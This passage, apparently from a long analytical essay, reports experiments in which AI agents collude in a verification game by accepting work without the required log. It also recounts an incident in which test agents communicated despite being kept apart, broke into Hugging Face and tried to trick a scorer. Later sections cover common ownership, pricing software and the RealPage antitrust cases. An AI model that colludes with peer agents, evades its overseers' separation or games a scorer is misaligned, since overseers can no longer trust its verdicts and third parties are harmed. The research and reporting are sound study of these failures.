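An episode counts as collusive only if both agents accept, so an operator that relied on this measure would wrongly conclude from the zeros that replacing one agent had solved the problem. With the reward stopped, the new agent never accepted, but the remaining agent still accepted in 73 per cent of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent for DeepSeek and 56 per cent for Gemini.

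If the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept it too. Pairs with one experienced GPT-6-Luna agent colluded within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. New DeepSeek pairs always colluded that quickly, so an experienced agent couldn't speed them up. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer used a different model.

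Repairing the communication channel worked much better. Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. Colluding agents accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents whose memory Cahyono had wiped never accepted it.

These results may overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono included only pairs that had begun colluding within ten episodes. The type of task matters too. In a small pilot where GPT-6-Luna searched databases, telling the agents that the reward had stopped reduced collusion to 1 episode in 25.

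### Reward, habit or concern for the partner

The reward clearly started the collusion. Cahyono also ran 15 pairs of each model for ten episodes without ever rewarding them, and none colluded. But the agents' continued acceptance after the reward stopped is little evidence of whether they were still seeking reward, because they no longer lost anything by accepting.

The penalty is a better test. With a 10-point penalty, accepting without the log earns an average of 10*p* − 10, which is at most zero, while rejecting earns at least zero. A reward-seeking agent that understood this would stop accepting. Agents facing the unexplained penalty had only four episodes to work out its cause. Those that received the message knew the cause, but DeepSeek and Gemini still mostly continued to collude, even though it lost them reward.

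What the agents learned while the reward was running probably explains more. In another GPT-6-Luna pilot, with five histories, Cahyono stopped the reward. Agents that could remember only their two most recent episodes stopped colluding at once. Agents that could remember five kept colluding for a while, then stopped as the rewarded episodes dropped out of their memory.

The repaired channel suggests that the impossible rule also matters, but agents don't always follow a rule when they can. When Luo and colleagues allowed messages long enough for the log, untrained Qwen agents still accepted work without a complete log in 35 per cent of verdicts, by the more lenient of two checks. The agents often failed to send the log. Cahyono's colluders, by contrast, had read the logs before they rejected the faulty work, so an operator may need to make sure that the evidence arrives as well as that agents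 can send it.

Evidence for conformity is mixed. When a newcomer that always rejected replaced a colluder's partner, the colluder's acceptance rate fell from 88 to 73 per cent for GPT-6-Luna and from 100 to 56 per cent for Gemini, but hardly changed for DeepSeek. Luo and colleagues paired an untrained Qwen agent with one they had trained to follow the rule, and the untrained agent accepted about as often as it did with another untrained agent (69 compared with 72.5 per cent).

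An agent might also accept because it values its partner's reward. When Cahyono told GPT-6-Luna that its partner was new, the model's acceptance rate stayed at 73 per cent, so loyalty to a particular partner seems unlikely. The model could still value the reward of whoever its partner is.

A small test with ten GPT-6-Luna histories measured concern for the partner more directly. After the verdicts, an auditor asked each agent whether it had received its partner's complete log, and said that the partner would lose 10 points if the agent answered "no". Answering "yes" would have been a lie, but it carried no penalty. An agent that cared only about the two rewards would therefore have lied at any positive λ. Colluding agents gave 60 answers and never lied, although they had accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work in those episodes. When their partner had admitted that its work might be wrong, they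 accepted it in only 2 of 27 cases.

The test makes it unlikely that concern for the partner was the main cause of GPT-6-Luna's collusion. It doesn't prove that λ was zero, because honesty could have outweighed that concern in the audit. The results fit better with Cahyono's own explanation that each agent had learned that a summary was enough evidence and kept believing this whoever its partner was.

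Training can change how agents respond to the same feedback. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with a separate reward that depended on evidence. Without the log, rejecting earned 0 and accepting lost 1. With the log, a correct verdict earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1. In ten-episode tests, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65 to 1 per cent, with no detectable change in how many tasks they solved. The trained agents still saw the shared game reward and were still told that their rejections were wrong. They learned this from one game, and nobody knows how well it carries over to other rules.

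### Helping peers in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and roughly 700 joined the attack. They were trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could get passing scores on tasks that many of them couldn't solve. Each agent's score depended only on its own task, unlike in the verification game, where the agents shared a reward.

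METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would be broadly useful and because they had "a general inclination to help their" peers. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others. One agent described doing this as altruistic, since the information would arrive only after its own run had ended.

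These sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Agents that recruited volunteers looked for those with little budget left, and some volunteers already believed the scorer would disqualify them. If an agent with a 2 per cent chance of passing can raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each by giving up its own, a λ of 0.007 is enough to make that worthwhile. Another agent abandoned an experiment when it judged the risk to its own task too high for the likely benefit.

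Self-interest also explains much of the cooperation. A general method of getting a passing score would have helped every agent, including those that worked on it, and METR found a few cases of agents trading help. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary of the investigation that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

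Some agents may simply have copied or obeyed others. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes reasoning, published by OpenAI, in which an agent justified continuing the attack on the grounds that its peers were doing it. He also reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work as subordinates of other agents was an important reason they deferred to one another. Anderson calls some of his claims about the incident speculative because many details remain unknown.

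METR's investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, so it doesn't establish that the agents put weight on each other's payoffs. It's plausible that they did, because Cassel and colleagues found models helping struggling peers in ordinary work. But an agent that merely deferred to its peers would act the same way whenever one asked for help that benefits the group. An experimenter could test for the difference by having one agent ask for something that would make other agents fail their tasks. A deferential agent would tend to comply, while one that valued its peers' payoffs would have a reason to refuse.

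## Evidence from real markets: shared owners and shared pricing software

In an experiment, a researcher can change who receives a reward and see whether an agent behaves differently. In real markets, operators seldom disclose what their agents maximise, and there appears to be no public dataset of deployed AI agents with a stated weight on rivals' profits. The closest evidence comes from common ownership of competing firms and from pricing software that one supplier provides to several competitors.

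Neither arrangement is quite like an agent with λ in its reward. Economists calculate the common-ownership weight from shareholdings, but the managers who set prices may ignore it, so ordinary prices might mean only that the weight wasn't used. Pricing software affects prices directly, but a supplier that serves competitors often pools their data, which can change prices even if every client cares only about itself. Firms in both settings also compete for years, so they could keep prices high through the threat of a price war. High prices might therefore have nothing to do with a weight.

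### How shareholdings become a weight

To use Salop and O'Brien's formula for λ, researchers need to know each investor's control over a firm as well as its shareholding. Large shareholdings are mostly public, but control is hard to observe. Researchers usually assume that it is proportional to shares, so the weight that firm 1 puts on firm 2 is

$$\lambda_{12} = \frac{\sum_i s_{i1}\,s_{i2}}{\sum_i s_{i1}^2}$$

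where $s_{i1}$ is investor *i*'s share of firm 1. Suppose two firms have these owners:

| Investor | Share of firm 1 | Share of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Family foundation | 20% | 0% |
| Index fund A | 6% | 6% |
| Index fund B | 6% | 6% |
| Active fund | 0% | 5% |
| Thousands of small investors | 68% | 83% |

The small investors barely affect the result, because the square of a tiny share is almost zero. The formula gives λ = 0.0072/0.0472 = 0.15 for firm 1 and λ = 0.0072/0.0097 = 0.74 for firm 2. At these values of λ, in the earlier market for loose substitutes, where selfish sellers charge 4, firm 1 would charge 4.42 and firm 2 would charge 4.92.

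The two index funds own only 12 per cent of firm 2, yet they determine most of its weight. If the active fund sold its stake to small investors, firm 2's λ would rise to 1, even if nobody's holdings in firm 1 changed. This strange prediction about how a manager would behave comes entirely from the assumption about control.

*Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-To-Eat Cereal Industry* (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, 2021) reports that Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street together held 21 per cent of the average large US company by 2017. Assuming proportional control, Backus and colleagues estimate that the typical weight on a competitor's profit (λ) rose from about 0.2 in 1980 to 0.7 in 2017. By the earlier formula for quantity competition, five equal firms with λ = 0.7 would compete like 1.3 selfish firms. Either many US industries are close to monopoly pricing, or much of this weight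 does not affect managers' decisions.

### Airline fares

*Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) compared changes in fares on US airline routes with changes in common ownership on the same routes. The measure of common ownership was the modified concentration index described earlier. Including common ownership raised measured concentration by ten times the increase that US authorities presume is likely to raise market power.

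According to Backus and colleagues' summary, an increase of 1,000 points was associated with fares 2 to 3 per cent higher. On a route with two equal airlines, 1,000 points corresponds to raising λ by 0.2. Azar and colleagues also used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons largely unrelated to any particular route.

The index multiplies ownership weights by market shares, so when an airline wins customers on a route, the index and fares may both change even if the airline's owners stay the same. Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022) tried to separate the two parts in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*. The index still predicted higher fares when they combined real market shares with placebo ownership data, but not when they combined real ownership data with placebo market shares. They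 concluded that market shares, not ownership, were behind the original result.

Dennis and colleagues also questioned how much control shareholders have. The original study measured control by voting rights, but investors can also influence managers by threatening to sell. When Dennis and colleagues measured control by that influence instead, the relationship lost statistical significance. At least one major airline was in bankruptcy protection during half of the quarters studied, and the relationship weakened considerably under the assumption that shareholders lost their control or their claim on profits during those periods.

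Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2022), in *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects”*, replied that the placebo market shares weren't fixed. Suppose two airlines each have half of a route and one leaves. Dennis and colleagues set the departed airline's share to zero but left the other's at 50 per cent. With λ = 0.6 in both directions, the placebo index falls from 0.3 to 0, as it would if common ownership had ended, even though the fall is due to the airline's exit. Fares often rise when a competitor leaves, so this error could hide a positive relationship between common ownership and fares.

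Azar and colleagues built a new measure from changes in λ between airlines that served a route in two successive quarters. Using only this variation in ownership, they estimated that fares were roughly 2.4 to 3.3 per cent higher with 1,000 extra points, a stronger relationship than in their original regressions. They rejected the bankruptcy adjustment because it assumed that nobody held the rights shareholders had lost, when creditors normally take them over.

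The reply corrects one of the two placebo tests but doesn't explain why placebo ownership combined with real market shares also predicted fares. Some of the original correlation may therefore still have come from the market shares. Azar and colleagues say that these regressions don't establish causation, because investors may buy airline stock for reasons related to future fares.

In another challenge, Kennedy, O'Brien, Song and Waehrer estimated a full model of airline competition and found no sign of harm from common ownership. *Research on the Competitive Consequences of Common Ownership* objects that they discarded 90 per cent of the available data for this estimate, and that Kennedy and colleagues' simpler regressions, which left market shares out of the ownership measure, also showed higher fares where common ownership was greater.

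A later airline study, *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, distinguishes investors who own several airlines from those who also own firms in other industries. Fares rose with common ownership among airlines but fell with common ownership across industries. Ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street was associated with lower fares, while ownership by other common shareholders was associated with higher fares.

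The study tested a model in which an investor with shares throughout the economy gains when an airline expands, because cheaper flights benefit the investor's other companies. A single λ between two airlines does not include this gain. A manager serving such an investor has a reason to lower prices, much like a seller that counts consumer surplus, but the manager counts only the benefits that go to companies in the investor's portfolio.

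### How prices can rule out a weight

Backus and colleagues tested λ in the US breakfast cereal market without using the concentration index. Economists can see the price of a box of cereal but not what it cost to make. For any assumed λ, however, they can use sales data on how readily shoppers switch brands to calculate the markup, then subtract it from the price to get the implied cost.

Suppose two similar cereal makers sell in two towns, and demand follows the earlier formula for differentiated products. If each maker sells *q* boxes and its rival gains γ customers for every customer the maker loses, the markup is *q*/(1−λγ).

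| | Town with loyal shoppers | Town where shoppers switch |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a box | 5 | 5 |
| Boxes sold by each maker | 3 | 3 |
| Customers the rival gains for every 10 lost | 2 | 8 |
| Implied cost if λ = 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Implied cost if λ = ½ | 1.67 | 0.00 |

The boxes come from the same factory, so a difference in shoppers' loyalty can't make them cost 1.67 to produce in one town and nothing in the other. These prices therefore fit λ = 0 and count against λ = ½. If the makers had λ = ½, the costs implied by their prices would be the same in both towns when calculated with λ = ½ and different when calculated with λ = 0.

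Real costs vary, so Backus and colleagues first removed the variation that ingredients and other features of a cereal could explain. They then checked whether the remaining cost moved with things that affect markups but not costs. For example, a rise in the price of rice shouldn't make Wheaties, a wheat cereal, more expensive to produce, but it may let the maker charge more if competing rice cereals go up in price. Of two assumed weights, the one that produces the weaker connection fits better, though this doesn't prove that it is exactly right.

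The data covered about 1,600 supermarkets in six US cities from 2007 to 2016. Four companies sold roughly 85 per cent of the cereal, and their calculated weights differed widely. Kellogg's weight on competitors was only 0.08 to 0.20 because it had large shareholders with little stake in its rivals, including a foundation with 20 to 30 per cent of its shares. General Mills had weights of 0.4 to 0.8. The weights for Quaker Oats, which belongs to PepsiCo, sometimes exceeded 1.

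Kellogg's should therefore have had low margins and Quaker high ones, but Backus and colleagues found the opposite. Post, the fourth company, changed owners and moved in and out of stock indexes, but its prices generally didn't follow those changes. The formal test strongly favoured the model in which firms maximise only their own profits.

Backus and colleagues also tested whether managers act on only a fraction of the calculated weight. They rejected any fraction of 30 per cent or more but couldn't distinguish smaller fractions from zero. For a pair of firms with a calculated weight of 0.7, the actual λ could still be as high as about 0.2. The test also depends on a correct model of demand, proportional control and one-off price competition, so a rejection could mean one of those assumptions was wrong.

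In an airline-style regression on cereal, an increase of 1,000 points was associated with prices 3 to 4 per cent lower. It is hard to see why common owners would make cereal cheaper, so the result is better evidence against the regression than for common ownership. For this reason, I find the cereal test more convincing than the airline regressions, but it covers only one industry. Models of economy-wide harm, such as Ederer and Pellegrino's, start from the calculated weights, so they can't show whether managers act on those weights.

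If an operator entered the calculated λ in its pricing agent's reward, the price would reflect shareholders' interests without depending on a manager to act on them. This would remove much of the uncertainty about managers. A weak effect of common ownership today is therefore little reason to expect a weak effect when agents take their owners' portfolios into account.

### When a supplier would weigh all its clients' profits

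A supplier of pricing software has a reason to care about its clients' combined profit, since more profitable clients can pay more for the software. But Joseph Harrington showed in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (2022) that the supplier may still have no reason to soften competition between them, because each client decides separately whether to buy.

In the market for loose substitutes, suppose two clients use software that makes both charge the same price. If one cancels, it is free to choose its most profitable price. The most that a client would pay for the software is its profit with it minus its profit after cancelling:

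| Price set by the software | Profit with the software | Profit after cancelling, if the other client's price stays the same | Highest fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (competitive) | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 18.1 | −0.6 |
| 6 (joint monopoly) | 18.0 | 20.3 | −2.3 |

Software that sets the joint monopoly price raises both clients' profits by 2, but a client would gain more by dropping the software and undercutting the other, so the supplier would have to pay its clients to stay. The supplier does best by offering software that sets the competitive price on average and earning its fee from something else.

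In Harrington's model, firms pay that fee for software that adjusts prices to changes in demand. Outsourcing pricing leaves the average price at the competitive level but makes prices follow demand more closely, which raises profits and harms buyers. A regulator could therefore find harm to buyers even when the supplier put no weight on its clients' combined profit.

The result changes if the remaining client's software retaliates when the other client cancels. If it returned to the competitive price of 4, the client that left would earn only 16, so that client would pay up to 2 for software that set the joint monopoly price. Each client would also pay up to 2 if both agreed to adopt the software together. A supplier has more reason to build in a λ close to 1 when its software can identify which competitors are clients, leaving is difficult, or clients decide jointly.

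### Rents and petrol

The best-known case of shared pricing software involves RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends apartment rents. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) that landlords used RealPage's products for nearly one in four apartments in US multi-unit buildings.

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) collected data on which management companies adopted pricing software between 2005 and 2019, along with rents and occupancy in their buildings. Adopters lowered rents more in downturns and raised them more in recoveries, as Harrington's model predicts, but this pattern alone would not show that they had stopped competing.

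They then ran a test similar to the one for cereal. It favoured a model in which landlords using the same software maximised their joint profit (λ = 1 on each other) over one in which each maximised its own. The estimated increase in markup averaged $25 a month across 4.2 million apartments, or about $1.3 billion a year. Calder-Wang and Kim's slides for a presentation at the Federal Trade Commission in February 2026 give $53 a month instead. The two figures come from the same month, yet one is more than double the other, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

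The slides also report no coordination between landlords that used *different* software. Those landlords presumably faced similar local demand and could also have feared price wars, so the contrast makes the shared supplier a more likely cause of the coordination. The contrast doesn't show how the supplier caused it. The software might have put weight on all clients' profits, or the landlords might have used it to carry out an understanding among themselves. Calder-Wang and Kim say that their results aren't forensic evidence of price fixing.

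The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated a higher figure, about $70 a month and $3.8 billion in 2023, according to Bisnow's *Rent-Setting Algorithms Added $3.8B To Tenants' Bills In 2023*. This figure covers only the effect of coordination and leaves out any savings from setting rents more accurately. The council's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) took its estimates of how renters respond to prices from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper, so the figure is not independent confirmation of their result.

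German petrol stations gained access to algorithmic pricing software around 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set prices. A station might adopt the software because its margins are already changing, so they used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict adoption at individual stations.

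In a 2020 working paper on the same data, Assad reported that adoption raised margins by an average of 9 per cent at stations with local competitors but didn't raise them at stations without any. In places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software but rose by 28 per cent if both did. Weaker competition can explain this pattern, which is hard to attribute to better demand forecasts because those should also have helped stations with no competitors.

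The petrol study provides weaker evidence than the rental study about whether sellers put weight on rivals' profits, because nobody could observe whether two neighbouring stations had the same supplier. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe how a common supplier could act as the hub of a cartel, with its clients as the spokes. But separate algorithms could also have learned to keep prices high with no weight on rivals' profits (λ = 0), as the Q-learning sellers did in simulations.

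### A weight chosen alone and a weight chosen together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, but US competition law does not forbid high prices as such. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, explains that courts have generally allowed firms to set prices independently, even when each expects the others to keep theirs high. One practical reason, as the judge Stephen Breyer pointed out, is that a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors are likely to react.

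An operator that gives its own agent λ = ½, without any understanding with a rival, therefore probably hasn't broken Section 1, even though buyers pay more. If two competing operators promise each other to use that weight, they have an agreement to limit competition, and it should matter little that they agreed on a weight rather than a price. An operator that deliberately shows rivals its agent's weight, as in strategic delegation, falls between these cases, because a court may see this as an invitation to collude.

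A shared supplier makes an agreement easier to allege, because every client has a contract with it. Dorner (2021) thought that it was too early to change the law for self-learning algorithms that collude on their own, but that centralised pricing algorithms might already justify legislation. McQuade (2025, *Iowa Law Review*) argues that existing antitrust law doesn't adequately cover RealPage's arrangement.

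Shareholdings fall under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which covers share purchases that may substantially reduce competition but exempts shares held solely as an investment. Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in 2024 over their stakes in competing coal producers. In August 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. Dennis and colleagues warn that strict limits on common ownership would make it harder for ordinary savers to spread their risks.

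### The RealPage cases

The US Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes three main allegations: that landlords shared confidential data, including signed leases and occupancy, through RealPage's software; that they agreed to use it knowing it would align their rents; and that RealPage used its store of data to monopolise the market for such software.

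Some of the software's alleged features resemble a weight on rivals' profits. For example, it had "guardrails", rules that overrode its usual calculations and tended to push competing landlords' rents above the competitive level. But the government also alleged that landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the software's design.

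RealPage and the department proposed a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported. The main restrictions in the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) are:

- When the software recommends a rent, it can't use confidential data from competing landlords, apart from narrow exceptions.
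- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- If the software limits how far a recommendation can change in a day, the limit must be the same for increases and decreases, and the landlord must choose it.
- RealPage can't reward landlords for accepting a recommendation or make it hard for them to reject one.

These rules restrict the software's data and features but don't directly restrict what it may maximise. A supplier could in principle estimate neighbouring landlords' profits from public rents and give them a positive weight in the software's objective, without using confidential data. Doing so might still break the Sherman Act, but an inspector who checked only the software's input data would miss it. The settlement provides for a three-year monitor, who may have a better chance of finding it.

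The settlement contains no admission of wrongdoing, and it doesn't end every case. A judge approved a settlement with the landlord Greystar in March 2026 (Fowler, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, 2026), and one with LivCor was approved in July (Mealey's, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*, 2026). The Department of Justice also proposed terms for Willow Bridge in July (*Proposed Final Judgment*, 2026). North Carolina was still pursuing its own case in May (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*).

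Renters brought separate lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 apartment owners and managers. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

The settlements cover people who rented apartments priced with the software between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who was right.

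If the estimate of $25 a month is correct, $360 million equals about three and a half months of renters' overpayments. The comparison is rough because a settlement reflects each side's chances in court as well as the harm. The settlements also leave open whether clients that separately buy the same software have made an agreement with each other.

### New statutes and European rules

California and New York have passed laws specifically on shared pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry and covers any pricing method used by two or more people that relies on competitors' data to influence a price. It bans using or distributing such a method as part of an anticompetitive agreement, and coercing anyone to adopt the prices the method recommends. The law also makes it easier to bring a case, because a complaint no longer has to include facts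 that tend to rule out independent action.

A firm that builds its own agent and gives it a positive λ would generally fall outside AB 325, since no other firm uses the method. Two firms that buy the same agent could fall within it if the agent uses competitors' data, which it would normally need to estimate their profits. Even then, they would be liable only if there was also an agreement or coercion.

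New York's law took effect in December 2025 and covers only residential rents. It targets software that collects data from several landlords, analyses them and recommends rents or other lease terms. Both the supplier and a landlord that knowingly or recklessly follows the recommendations can be liable. Unlike RealPage's federal settlement, the law isn't limited to confidential data. RealPage challenged the law in federal court before it took effect, arguing that it restricts free speech.

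Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", which include looser forms of coordination. A firm may still adapt independently to what its competitors do, so a weight it chooses alone is probably lawful in the EU too. The European Commission warns in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors that firms can exchange sensitive information through a shared algorithm.

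In the 2016 *Eturas* case, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian booking platform shared by travel agencies. The platform's operator had sent the agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts, then built the cap into the software. The court held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting publicly. By the same reasoning, firms could be at legal risk if they kept using a supplier's AI agents after the supplier told them that the agents would protect all clients' margins.

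A partial shareholding can also contribute to an antitrust case in Europe. In June 2025 the European Commission fined the food-delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for dividing up national markets, exchanging sensitive information and agreeing not to hire each other's staff. The Commission said Delivery Hero's minority stake in Glovo had made the collusion easier. Owning the stake wasn't itself illegal, so a λ that arises only from shareholdings would not lead to a similar fine without further conduct.
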